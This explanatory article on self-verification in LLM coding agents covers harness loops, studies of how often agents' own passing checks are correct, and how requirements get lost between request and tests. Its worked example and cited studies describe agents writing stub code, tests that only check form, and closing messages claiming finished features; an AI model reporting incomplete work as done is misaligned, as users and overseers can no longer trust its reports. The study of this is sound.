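# Self-verification in LLM coding agents: why validation stages can approve incomplete or unfinished code

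## Coding agents, tests and the plan, implement and validate loop

In self-verification, a coding agent's language model decides whether the software it has just written is finished. A user types a request, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The agent reads the project's files, changes the code, runs some tests, and then either keeps working or reports that it is done. Sometimes that report is wrong. The code may be missing part of the request, or it may contain a stub, which looks like a feature because it has, for example, a button or a function name, but lacks the feature's behaviour. Premature acceptance is a decision to stop before the code meets the task.

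### The agent and its harness

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open files, run programs or retain information between sessions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the harness as the software that supplies these abilities. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. Their definition of a harness covers everything around the model, including the loop that calls it repeatedly, the tools it may use and the safety controls on those tools. Many writers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines a coding agent as an LLM agent whose tools let it read and write files and execute programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

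The model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time, including the request, the standing instructions, the files the model has opened and the output of every command. All of this must fit in the context window, which Bolin (2026) defines in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that one call can use, counting input and output. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and long runs approach the limit. The harness then replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers in *How the agent loop works* that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A requirement that the user typed at the start can therefore be missing from later calls even though the user still expects the model to meet it.

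Programmers check code with tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. A unit test calls one small piece, often a single function, with fixed inputs and compares the output with an expected value. Unit tests are fast and show which function is faulty. An end-to-end test uses the whole application the way a user would, which is slower but catches faults in how the pieces fit together. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives an example for web pages: start the application, open the edited page in a browser, click the new button, confirm that the page changes as it should, and check the browser's console for new errors.

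The agent can read and run the project's tests, and it can write more. Researchers keep a separate set of tests that the agent can't access. They run this hidden evaluator after the agent stops, and its result determines whether the study counts the task as solved.

### The loop, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the phases blend together. Written out as a program, with the phases pulled apart, the loop looks like this:

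```
plan = model(request, project)
loop:
    code    = model(plan, code, results)      # implement
    results = run(the model's chosen checks)  # run checks
    verdict = model(request, code, results)   # judge
    if verdict is "done":         stop        # the agent ends the run
    if turns or money run out:    stop        # a budget ends the run
    if an outside rule applies:   stop        # the harness ends the run
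    plan    = model(plan, results)            # repair and repeat
```

The candidate is the first complete attempt that someone could evaluate. The validation stage consists of running the checks and judging the results. When the agent that wrote the code also chooses the checks, runs them and interprets the results, this stage is called self-verification.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
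|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The request and the files the model has opened | A list of changes, explicit or implied | The model |
| Implement | The plan, the current code, earlier results | Edited files | The model writes; the harness applies the edits |
| Run checks | A command, such as one that runs the test suite | Pass counts and error messages | The model picks the check; the computer produces the result |
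| Judge | The request, code and results, so far as they remain in the context window | "Done" or "not done" | The model |
| Stop or repeat | The verdict, the turn count, the money spent | A final message or another round | The harness, usually by following the model's verdict |

The judging step uses the user's request, the code the model wrote, and the results the computer produced by running the commands the model chose.

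Most production harnesses have no separate code for planning, implementing and validating. Bolin describes how the Codex harness sends the prompt to the model and gets back either a request for a tool call or a message for the user. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. A message with no tool call ends the turn. Running the tests is just another tool call. Agents nearly always run some check before they stop, but this basic loop doesn't require it. The research harness mini-SWE-agent, at about 100 lines, is the simplest example. Its loop, which Barbaste and colleagues reproduce, queries the model, executes any commands in the reply and repeats until an exit message appears.

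A few harnesses do part of the checking themselves. Aider, an open-source tool, applies the model's edits, looks for syntax errors and failing tests, and returns any problems to the model, by default up to three times. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that writes production code for the video app Kuaishou. One validation layer compares the code with the plan, another compiles it and runs integration checks, and the system returns failures to the agent as targeted repair instructions. Comparing the code with the plan can't catch a requirement that was lost during planning.

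### Three ways a run can end

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives a precise notation for how the model and the harness divide the work. Let *x* be the state of the run and *c* the model's reply. The harness is a function *h* that maps them to the next state, *h*(*x*, *c*), which may be a halt, written **1**. The model chooses *c*, but *h* determines which replies lead to a halt.

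When the agent stops itself, *h*(*x*, *c*) = **1** because the reply, *c*, contains no tool call. Claude Code, Codex, Mistral Vibe and Pi all work this way, according to Barbaste and colleagues' comparison of stop conditions. The function checks the form of the reply but not the code.

When a budget runs out, the agent stops regardless of what the model would have done next. By default, Gemini CLI has a limit of 100 turns, and the Hermes harness has a limit of 90 iterations. Anthropic's developer kit for building on Claude Code sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one.

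With an outside rule, *h* depends on something the harness or another program examines. For example, Gemini CLI aborts a run after five identical tool calls, and in Claude Code's goal-based mode, a second model checks whether the user's stated condition is met each time the agent tries to stop.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says that a harness controls, among other things, when validation runs and when the agent may stop. In the self-stopping products, the harness leaves both decisions to the model. This design choice can change without notice. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that a harness update can alter how the loop terminates even when the model stays the same.

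A run that stops because it reaches its budget may leave half-written code behind, but nobody has accepted that code, and Anthropic's kit labels the run an error. If the model ends the run itself, the kit labels it "success", which the documentation explains as "Claude finished the task normally". The label records only how the loop ended, so a run can get it even if the code still contains a stub.

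### A worked example: exporting data

Take an invented web application for tracking expenses. Its developer asks a coding agent for a data-export feature with five requirements:

1. The account page has an "Export" button.
2. The button downloads the user's expenses as a CSV file (a plain-text table).
3. The user can limit the export to a range of dates.
4. The user can choose JSON, another common data format, instead of CSV.
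5. Expenses that the user has deleted do not appear in the export.

The agent opens the account page and the database code and draws up a plan with four items: button, CSV, date range, JSON. The fifth requirement stood at the end of the request, and it does not make it into the plan. The agent then builds the button, the CSV download and the date filter properly. For JSON it writes a placeholder, meaning to return to it:

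```python
def export_json(user, start, end):
    # TODO: add the expenses
    return "[]"
```

Next come the checks. The project already has 120 tests, and the agent adds one for each item in its plan. The test for JSON reads:

```python
def test_json_export():
    response = client.get("/export?format=json")
    assert response.status_code == 200
    json.loads(response.text)
```

This test requests the export and checks that the server replies without an error and that the reply is valid JSON. An empty list is valid JSON, so the test passes. All 124 tests pass. The model now has its plan, a test for every item, and a line of output showing no failures. It treats the work as done and sends a closing message stating that data export is in place, in CSV and JSON, with a date filter, and that all tests pass. The message contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

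A hidden evaluator with one test per requirement would give a different result. To test the JSON requirement, it would load an account with known expenses and check that they appear in the file. To test the last requirement, it would first delete an expense.

| Requirement | State of the code | Agent's own test | Hidden evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export button | Built | Passes | Passes |
| CSV download | Built | Passes | Passes |
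| Date range | Built | Passes | Passes |
| JSON option | Stub | Passes | Fails |
| No deleted expenses | Forgotten | None | Fails |

The agent's check looks reasonable because it included the full existing test suite, which guards against damage to older features, and a new test for every planned item. But the new tests missed the requirement that the plan had left out, and the JSON test checked only the form of the reply, not its content. An end-to-end check would have exposed the stub, because clicking the button and opening the file shows that it is empty. It would have caught the problem with deleted expenses only if the tester remembered that requirement and deleted an expense first.

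"Finished" has three easily confused meanings here. The first is that the code runs, which it does, since the application starts and the export page loads without an error. The second is that the code passes the visible tests, and it passes all 124. The third is that the code does what the developer asked, and it meets three of the five requirements. A computer can check whether code runs and whether it passes a given test, but no command in this project compares the code with the developer's request, which is in ordinary language. In self-verification, the model makes that comparison, with the passing tests as evidence.

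### Origins of the loop in 2023

Four papers from the spring of 2023 presented early versions of this cycle. They differ in the information the model had when it revised its work.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which a model revised its work using only its own feedback. The model wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it, for at most four rounds or until its comments indicated that no further changes were needed. With GPT-4, the share of programs it optimised rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On mathematics problems the score barely rose (92.9% to 93.1%), because the model could not tell whether an answer contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of instances. Gains on mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source could identify the wrong answers.

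*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added code execution. Its agent wrote up to six unit tests for each programming problem, ran its solution against them, wrote itself a short note on any failure and tried again. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the tests. Of the MBPP solutions that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong solution passes, the loop ends prematurely and the agent submits it, and this happened even on problems that needed only a single function. Still, the agent did better with the tests than without them. On 50 hard Rust problems, it solved 68% with the full method, 60% with a single attempt and no loop, and 52% with the loop but no tests.

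*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) introduced Self-Debugging, in which the model looked at execution results and explained its own code in plain language. Accuracy improved by up to 12% on benchmarks with unit tests, and by 2 to 3% on a database-query benchmark without them.

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model still wrote the critique but based it on the output of a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. On a set of school mathematics problems, one GPT-3.5 model's score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter but fell to 68.3% when the model critiqued its work without a tool. ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. Unaided critique can help, but across the four papers it is the less dependable source of feedback.

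Running code did not by itself give these systems an independent check on their work. CRITIC returns an answer as soon as the model labels it correct in its critique. Reflexion stops when the code passes tests that the model wrote. Self-Debugging, as Shinn and colleagues noted, relied on correct test cases supplied with the problem, and a developer who asks for a new feature rarely has those. Among current products, Barbaste and colleagues single out Aider's cycle of errors and repairs as a practical application of this research.

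### The benchmarks

Research on coding agents has moved from single functions to whole projects, and it often uses three benchmarks with hidden evaluators. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. Human reviewers screened the issues for clear wording and fair tests. The agent gets an issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, works the same way but has longer tasks that usually require changes to several files. Terminal-Bench gives the agent command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or configuring a server, then tests the state of the machine after the agent finishes.

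*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness, which confounds their effects. In the spring of 2026, the developers of OpenHands, a large open-source harness, reported 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and those of the tiny mini-SWE-agent reported over 74%. They used different models, so readers can infer little about either loop from the small gap. The score also doesn't show whether the agent judged its own work complete. A task may fail because the budget ran out, or it may fail after the agent declared the work complete. To count premature acceptances, researchers have to record when the agent chose to stop and compare that decision with the results of the hidden tests.

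## How much a passing self-check tells us

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' own checks of their first candidates with the verdicts of a hidden evaluator. Across ten agents, only about half of the candidates that passed the agent's first round of checks were correct.

### Replaying the first candidate

The study covers terminal agents, which are coding agents that work entirely by typing commands. Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark and obtained 2,669 recorded runs. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All ran in the same lightweight harness, Terminus-2, whose standing prompt contains no instruction for the model to test its work.

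Three language models then judged the recordings without seeing the benchmark results. Each judge marked the command that completed the first candidate, meaning complete code, whether or not it was correct. Plans, stubs and obviously unfinished code did not count, and 107 runs never produced a candidate. The judges next read the agent's first round of checks, which ended when the agent began a repair. They classed the result as an error, no error, or no usable result (if a check timed out, for example).

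To get that verdict, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task environment, replayed the recorded commands up to the marked one, and applied the benchmark's official evaluator to the resulting state. This gave a valid verdict in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

In one recording, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. The full proof it wrote became the candidate, and the replay showed that it was wrong. The agent's next command compiled the file and returned an error in line 13. The agent corrected the faulty step, compiled again without an error and stopped. The official evaluator accepted the final version. In the study's terms, this run had a wrong candidate, a detected error and a successful repair.

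The judges counted an error as detected if the evidence appeared in the output of a check, even if the agent overlooked it. The detection rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the agents noticed their mistakes in that first round.

### What the checks caught

The averages below give each of the ten agents equal weight. The range runs from the lowest agent to the highest.

| Measure | Definition | Mean | Range |
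|---|---|---|---|
| Checks attempted | Share of runs with a candidate in which the agent checks it | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Usable results | Share of attempted checks that give evidence either way | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Wrong candidates detected | Share of wrong candidates for which the check shows an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error signals correct | Share of candidates with an error signal that are in fact wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
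| Correct candidates passed | Share of correct candidates for which the check shows no error | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Pass reliability | Share of candidates with no error signal that are correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Detected errors repaired | Share of detected wrong candidates that end in a correct solution | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents rarely skipped the check, although the harness did not require it. When a check showed an error, the error was nearly always real. But the checks missed almost four in ten wrong candidates, and the agents failed to fix half of the errors the checks found.

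The work after the first candidate still raised average accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, from 31.93% for first candidates to 57.34% for final solutions. Qwen3.5-9B gained the least (14.6 points) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the most (36.5). Agents that repaired more of their detected errors also finished with higher accuracy (*r* = 0.98). This correlation is weak evidence of cause, because it covers only ten agents and successful repairs count towards final accuracy, but Luo and colleagues took it as a reason to train agents on checking and repair.

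Agents sometimes corrected wrong candidates that had passed the first round of checks. Multiplying each agent's rates (the share of candidates that were wrong, the share of those it detected, and the share of detected ones it repaired) accounts for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Most of the remaining 7 must come from these later corrections, made through further checks or unprompted edits. The 51.52% therefore describes the first round, and the agent's final "done" may be somewhat more or less reliable.

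The judges are the weakest part of the method. One of them, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents. Luo and colleagues corrected the labels of 20 recordings by hand, and the three judges matched those labels between 77% and 87% of the time. When all three judged the same recording, they agreed exactly on the location of the candidate in 74.29% of cases and on the reading of the check in 85.16%. A majority vote settled most disagreements. Errors in location matter most, because a judge that places the candidate too early counts half-finished work as a wrong candidate. That would lower the initial accuracy and exaggerate the later gain. Small differences between agents in the table may be labelling noise, but an error of this size is very unlikely to explain the difference between a pass reliability of 52% and one of 90%.

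### Why half of the passes are wrong

The checks passed 90% of correct candidates and caught 61% of wrong ones. Still, only about half of the candidates that passed were correct, because most of the first candidates were wrong.

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *c* the share of correct candidates that pass the agent's check, and *a* the miss rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that pass. Among all candidates, a fraction *pc* are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*a* are wrong and pass. Bayes' rule divides the correct passes by all passes:

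pass reliability = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Take 100 candidates, 31 of them correct, which is close to the average in the study. Let *c* be 0.90 and *a* be 0.386, which is what remains after the 61.4% that the checks detect. (This counts the few unusable results as misses.)

| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Wrong candidates | 27 | 42 | 69 |
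| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 55 candidates that pass, 28 are correct (51%). In the same table, 42 of the 45 candidates that fail are wrong (93%), which is why error signals looked so trustworthy. That rate is high partly because 69 of the 100 candidates were wrong to begin with.

A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by *c*/*a*, here about 2.3. This factor measures the check alone, whereas pass reliability also depends on how well the agent writes code, so an agent with a higher factor can have lower pass reliability. Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75% of its wrong candidates, and its factor was about 3.1. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 57.79%, and its factor was about 2.1. Yet pass reliability was 67.32% for Opus and 29.75% for Qwen, because 49% of Opus's first candidates were correct, compared with 12% of Qwen's.

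The four agents with the highest initial accuracy had the four lowest detection rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a similar pattern with fixed tests. In a comparison of 17 models, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the HumanEval benchmark's original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that stronger models make fewer gross mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to catch.

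By the same formula, if 31% of candidates are correct, halving the miss rate to 19.3% would raise the share of passing candidates that are correct from 51% to about 68%. Raising that share to 90% would require a miss rate of about 4.5%.

### Passing tests at the end of the work

Luo and colleagues studied the first check, using models that are no longer the newest. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the last test before the agent stopped, using ten agents that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of the benchmark's 73 tasks, an agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages, extending its own code as it goes. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent is never shown the results.

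The agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended on a failing test. By Bayes' rule, about 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones ended on a passing test, so a pass multiplied the odds of correctness by only 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's stages were correct almost as often after a failing test (68.1%) as after a passing one (68.6%). Because stages differ in difficulty, Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage, and the gap remained small (52.9% against 47.9%).

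These passes are less informative than the first checks in the terminal study, probably partly because they come later. An agent that repairs its code until the tests pass will end most stages on a pass, whether or not the code is right. By then, it has already used most of the information the tests could provide.

In this benchmark, the base rate strongly affected how often a passing self-test from the same agents was right. After a stage that passed the hidden tests, the next stage passed them 70.2% of the time overall and 71.3% of the time when it ended on a passing self-test. After a stage that failed them, those rates were 22.6% and 24.5%, so most of the passing self-tests there were wrong.

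Passes were more reliable when agents fixed issues in established projects. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a self-test as passed when the agent ran the project's tests on its changed code and the output showed passes and no failures. About 30% of the runs with a passed self-test failed the hidden tests, so pass reliability was near 70%. Passes were even more reliable in Shinn and colleagues' tests with single Python functions. These differences do not show which check is better, because a higher *p* raises pass reliability even when the check stays the same.

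Yang and colleagues also recorded what happened after the first passing self-check. In the small harness mini-SWE-agent, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, and in 80–87% of these runs it then submitted the patch it already had. When it did change the patch, the changes helped slightly overall. For every 100 changed patches, about 12 more went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20 more per 100 went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Further work after a pass therefore does not reliably fix defects that the check missed.

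### Repeating the loop

An agent that finds an error can repair the code and check it again. Suppose the code entering this loop is wrong. In each round, the check misses the defect with probability *a*, in which case the agent stops with wrong code. Otherwise the agent attempts a repair, which works with probability *r*. If the repair fails, the code is still wrong and the agent checks it again.

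Let *W* be the probability that the agent eventually accepts wrong code. It can do so in this round, with probability *a*, or it can catch the defect, fail to repair it and face the same probability *W* again:

*W* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)*W*

Solving for *W* gives

*W* = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

The two terms in the denominator correspond to the two ways the loop can end, a miss or a successful repair, and *W* is the share of endings that are misses. With *a* = 0.386 and *r* = 0.49, *W* is about 56%.

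| Change | *a* | *r* | Wrong code eventually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.49 | 56% |
| Half as many misses | 0.193 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Twice as many repairs | 0.386 | 0.98 | 39% |
| Perfect repair | 0.386 | 1.00 | 39% |

Better repair has a limited effect because an agent can't repair a defect that its check has missed. Even with perfect repair, *W* equals *a*. Reducing misses, by contrast, helps in every round.

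These percentages are illustrative, since the formula assumes that rounds are independent, that *a* and *r* stay the same across rounds, that repaired code is accepted and that the budget never runs out. The value of *r* is also too high, because Luo and colleagues measured whether a detected error was gone by the end of the run, which may include several repair attempts. If the 49% covers the rest of the run, the formula gives a repair rate of about 27% per round, and *W* rises to about 70%. As a rough comparison, the study's 25.4-point gain means that about 37% of wrong first candidates ended up right, net of any correct ones that later broke. The other 63% or so stayed wrong, although some of those runs may have ended without the agent accepting its code.

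Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published a close relative of this formula. They asked a model the same question again over several rounds, showing it only its previous answer. If the model keeps a correct answer with probability *k* and corrects a wrong one with probability *g*, then accuracy *A* changes from one round to the next as follows:

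*A*(next) = *kA* + *g*(1 − *A*)

Accuracy then moves towards *g* / (1 − *k* + *g*), whatever its starting value. For example, a model with *k* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.20 would settle at 80%. In tests with eight models and eight datasets, the curves predicted from a single round closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds. If the model never spoils a correct answer (*k* = 1), accuracy approaches 100%. A coding agent's loop has no such guarantee, because the agent decides after each check whether to continue, and it stops if the check misses an error.

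### Defects that the check always misses

The independence assumption matters when an agent repeats a check, because an average miss rate of 38.6% can arise in two ways. Each wrong candidate might have a 38.6% chance of passing each check. Alternatively, 38.6% of wrong candidates might have a defect that the check never detects, while the check always catches the rest.

Repeating the check can distinguish these cases, which a single check can't do. If the agent requires three passes in a row, the share of wrong candidates that get through falls to about 6% (0.386³) when misses are random, but stays at 38.6% when defects are invisible to the check. For an individual invisible defect, *a* = 1, and the loop formula gives *W* = 1 for any repair rate, because the agent never sees a failure and so never attempts a repair.

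Both defects in the expense-tracking application from the previous section are of this kind. All 124 of its tests would pass again if they were rerun.

The loop can accept fewer defects than the 56% above if the check misses the same ones every time. If 38.6% of defects are invisible to the check, but it always catches all the others and the agent keeps trying until it has repaired them, the loop accepts only that 38.6%. If misses are random, each failed repair gives the defect another chance to pass the check. Assuming that misses are independent therefore overstates the value of repeated passes and can also overstate the danger of repeated repairs.

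Iyengar describes the general case by giving each candidate its own probability *q* of passing a single check. If *q* is always 0 or 1, a majority vote over any number of checks gives the same result as one check. If *q* lies in between, voting makes each candidate more likely to get the verdict that most checks would give it. This helps when a wrong candidate would fail most checks and hurts when it would pass most of them.

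Both effects appear in data from eight language models that judged answers to test questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls brought almost no benefit, because it raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly.

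### Drawing new candidates until one passes

Instead of repairing a rejected candidate, an agent can discard it and write a new one from scratch, which researchers call resampling. Suppose the agent continues until a candidate passes, and *p*, *c* and *a* stay the same throughout. Each candidate has probability *pc* of being correct and passing, and probability *s* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* of passing at all. The first candidate to pass is therefore correct with probability *pc*/*s*. This is the same pass reliability as before, however many candidates were rejected first.

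More draws do make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar's exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer with at most *N* draws is

(*pc*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

With the 100 candidates in the worked example, *s* is 0.55. The chance of submitting correct code is 28% with one draw, 41% with two and 50% with five, and it never exceeds 51%. With only one draw, the check lowers the chance from 31% to 28%, because it rejects three correct candidates and there is no second draw to replace them. Iyengar measured a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering an agent's single attempt at each issue through a language-model verifier cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

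Resampling can improve on an unchecked first attempt by at most pass reliability minus *p*, which is 20 points in the example. Making a check stricter or more lenient changes *a* and *c* together. A graph of *c* against *a* over all these settings is the check's ROC curve, and *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of resampling on a given problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimated the improvement from resampling for many pairs of models and found little gain on any of its tasks when a model checked its own answers.

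*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) identified a limit on resampling, which many researchers then hoped would let a cheap model match an expensive one by trying until its code passed the unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 per task on MBPP from models of different strengths. They used each benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of draws would have let them match it. People wrote the original tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how much worse the result would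 be with tests written by a model.

Pass reliability stays constant for any one task, but across tasks of varying difficulty, later passes are less reliable than earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first draw is then correct 84% of the time. The figure falls to 58% on the second draw and 42% on the third, and approaches 37%, the pass reliability of a hard task. It falls because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and a larger share of the programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong.

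Extra attempts can make results worse when a hidden bug does more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and ignored computing time. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero.

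## Checks that cover less than the task requires

A check always misses a defect if none of its tests covers the requirement that the code breaks. Requirements can be lost at four points between the user and the tests. The user may leave something out of the request. The agent's plan may omit or narrow parts of the request. The agent may then check its code against the plan instead of the request. A test may exercise only part of the behaviour it should check.

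A requirement that is missing from the request or the plan is usually missing from both the code and the tests, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. If a requirement reaches the code but not the tests, the code may still meet it, but nothing the agent runs confirms that. Small losses also compound. If each of the four steps preserves 90% of the requirements, and later steps never recover what earlier ones lost, the tests cover only about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

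### Requests that leave requirements out

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse coding agents perform when a request is incomplete. Its 100 tasks are built from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can question a simulated client, a language model that has the full requirements, until it decides to start coding. After that it gets no more help, and its software must pass every hidden acceptance test.

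The researchers also tested two models on the same tasks in two other conditions, one with only the request and no client, and the other with the complete requirements supplied at the start. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 tasks with the request alone, 49 after questioning the client and 75 with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5, 39 and 71. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that questioned the client, passed 67.

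Scores without a client are very low partly because the tests require particular commands and file formats. An agent that has to guess these can fail even if its software is otherwise sensible. The agent's own tests would not reveal the problem, because it would base them on the same guesses.

An agent can get an answer from the client and still misunderstand it. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, each agent answered 512 questions about what the clients wanted. Agents answered incorrectly for 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that were initially hidden but that the client had fully explained to them. When an agent's answer about a requirement was correct, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when the answer was incorrect. Misunderstanding may not explain the whole gap, because some requirements are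 probably hard both to explain and to build.

Benchmarks can hide this source of loss, because their task descriptions are often more detailed than what people type to an assistant. *Saving SWE-Bench* rewrote formal GitHub issues as short queries, modelled on usage data from a popular chat-based agent, and concluded that public benchmarks overestimated some models' abilities by more than 50%. The pass reliability of about 70% on SWE-bench Verified, from the previous section, would probably be lower for short requests, because fewer candidates would be correct to begin with.

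### Plans that narrow the request

Even a careful request leaves some requirements implicit. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool. An issue reported that importing a tab-separated (TSV) file removed spaces at the start and end of values, even with trimming switched off. The fix had to leave comma-separated (CSV) imports unchanged, but this requirement was implicit. An agent could change how spaces are handled for every format, write a test for TSV files, see it pass and stop. Unless an existing test covered spaces in CSV files, nothing would show that CSV imports had changed too.

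The benchmark has 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. For each task, the researchers used the developer's accepted change and the discussion around it to reconstruct a reference plan and an average of 4.53 implicit requirements. Three agent products attempted every task twice with each of six models, and solved 31.5% on average. A judge model then read the record of each run and marked which points of the reference plan the agent had covered.

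| Part of the reference plan | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| How to make it | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Constraints on the change, and how to validate it | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

All three agents found the right place to edit more often than they worked out the limits on the change or how to check it. OpenCode had the lowest coverage but solved the most tasks (33.0%, against 32.8% for Claude Code and 28.5% for Codex), so the differences in coverage may partly reflect how much of its reasoning each agent writes down.

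The judge also assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Missed requirements accounted for 24.5–46.0% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model, and planning errors for another 5.5–17.8%. Missed requirements were the largest category for most combinations, but assigning runs to the earliest stage makes that result more likely. Some of the implicit requirements may have been one developer's choices, although two of the researchers reviewed every one against the evidence.

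*TraceDev* (2026) attributes such omissions to a lack of traceability, or links from each requirement to the design and code that implement it. In its example, the multi-agent system ChatDev wrote a program that followed the main flow of a use case but left out some of the specified requirements. Without those links, neither ChatDev nor a reader could easily identify the missing requirements.

### Checks that follow the plan

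In the expense-tracking example, the agent could have found the forgotten fifth requirement by comparing the finished code with each line of the request. Agents often skip this comparison, even when their instructions call for it.

*VISTA* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) gave 14 agent systems complete designs for web and Android applications, with a picture of every page, a file describing its structure and a written description. It instructed the agents to study these materials before writing each page and to compare the page with them afterwards. The agents skipped the comparison in 73.0% of runs, and in 44.5% they never opened the pictures. They did run other checks, and verification made up 20% to 42% of their actions in the last fifth of a run, depending on the harness.

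The finished applications often looked more complete than they were. Human annotators had marked 8,487 interactive controls in the designs, and an automatic evaluator tried to find and operate each one in the running application. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower for making controls work than for putting them in the right place (on average 0.543 against 0.642, on a scale from 0 to 1). In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond, which is how a stub appears to a user. The average scores are a better guide to the scale of the problem, because each web design has about 325 marked controls on average and a single unresponsive one is enough to count an application in the 90.1%. The evaluator also disagreed with human inspectors in 12% of a small sample.

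A system can instead write its tests directly from the requirements. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes one that did this for 101 web applications and covered 575 of 647 reference test cases (88.9%). A case counted as covered if a matching test existed, whether or not that test would catch a fault. The cases it missed combined several conditions that the high-level requirements did not spell out.

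### Self-validation drift

Agents can also run a demanding check on a different target from the one the task sets. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-validation drift" for this and for checks that are too weak to show whether the task is complete.

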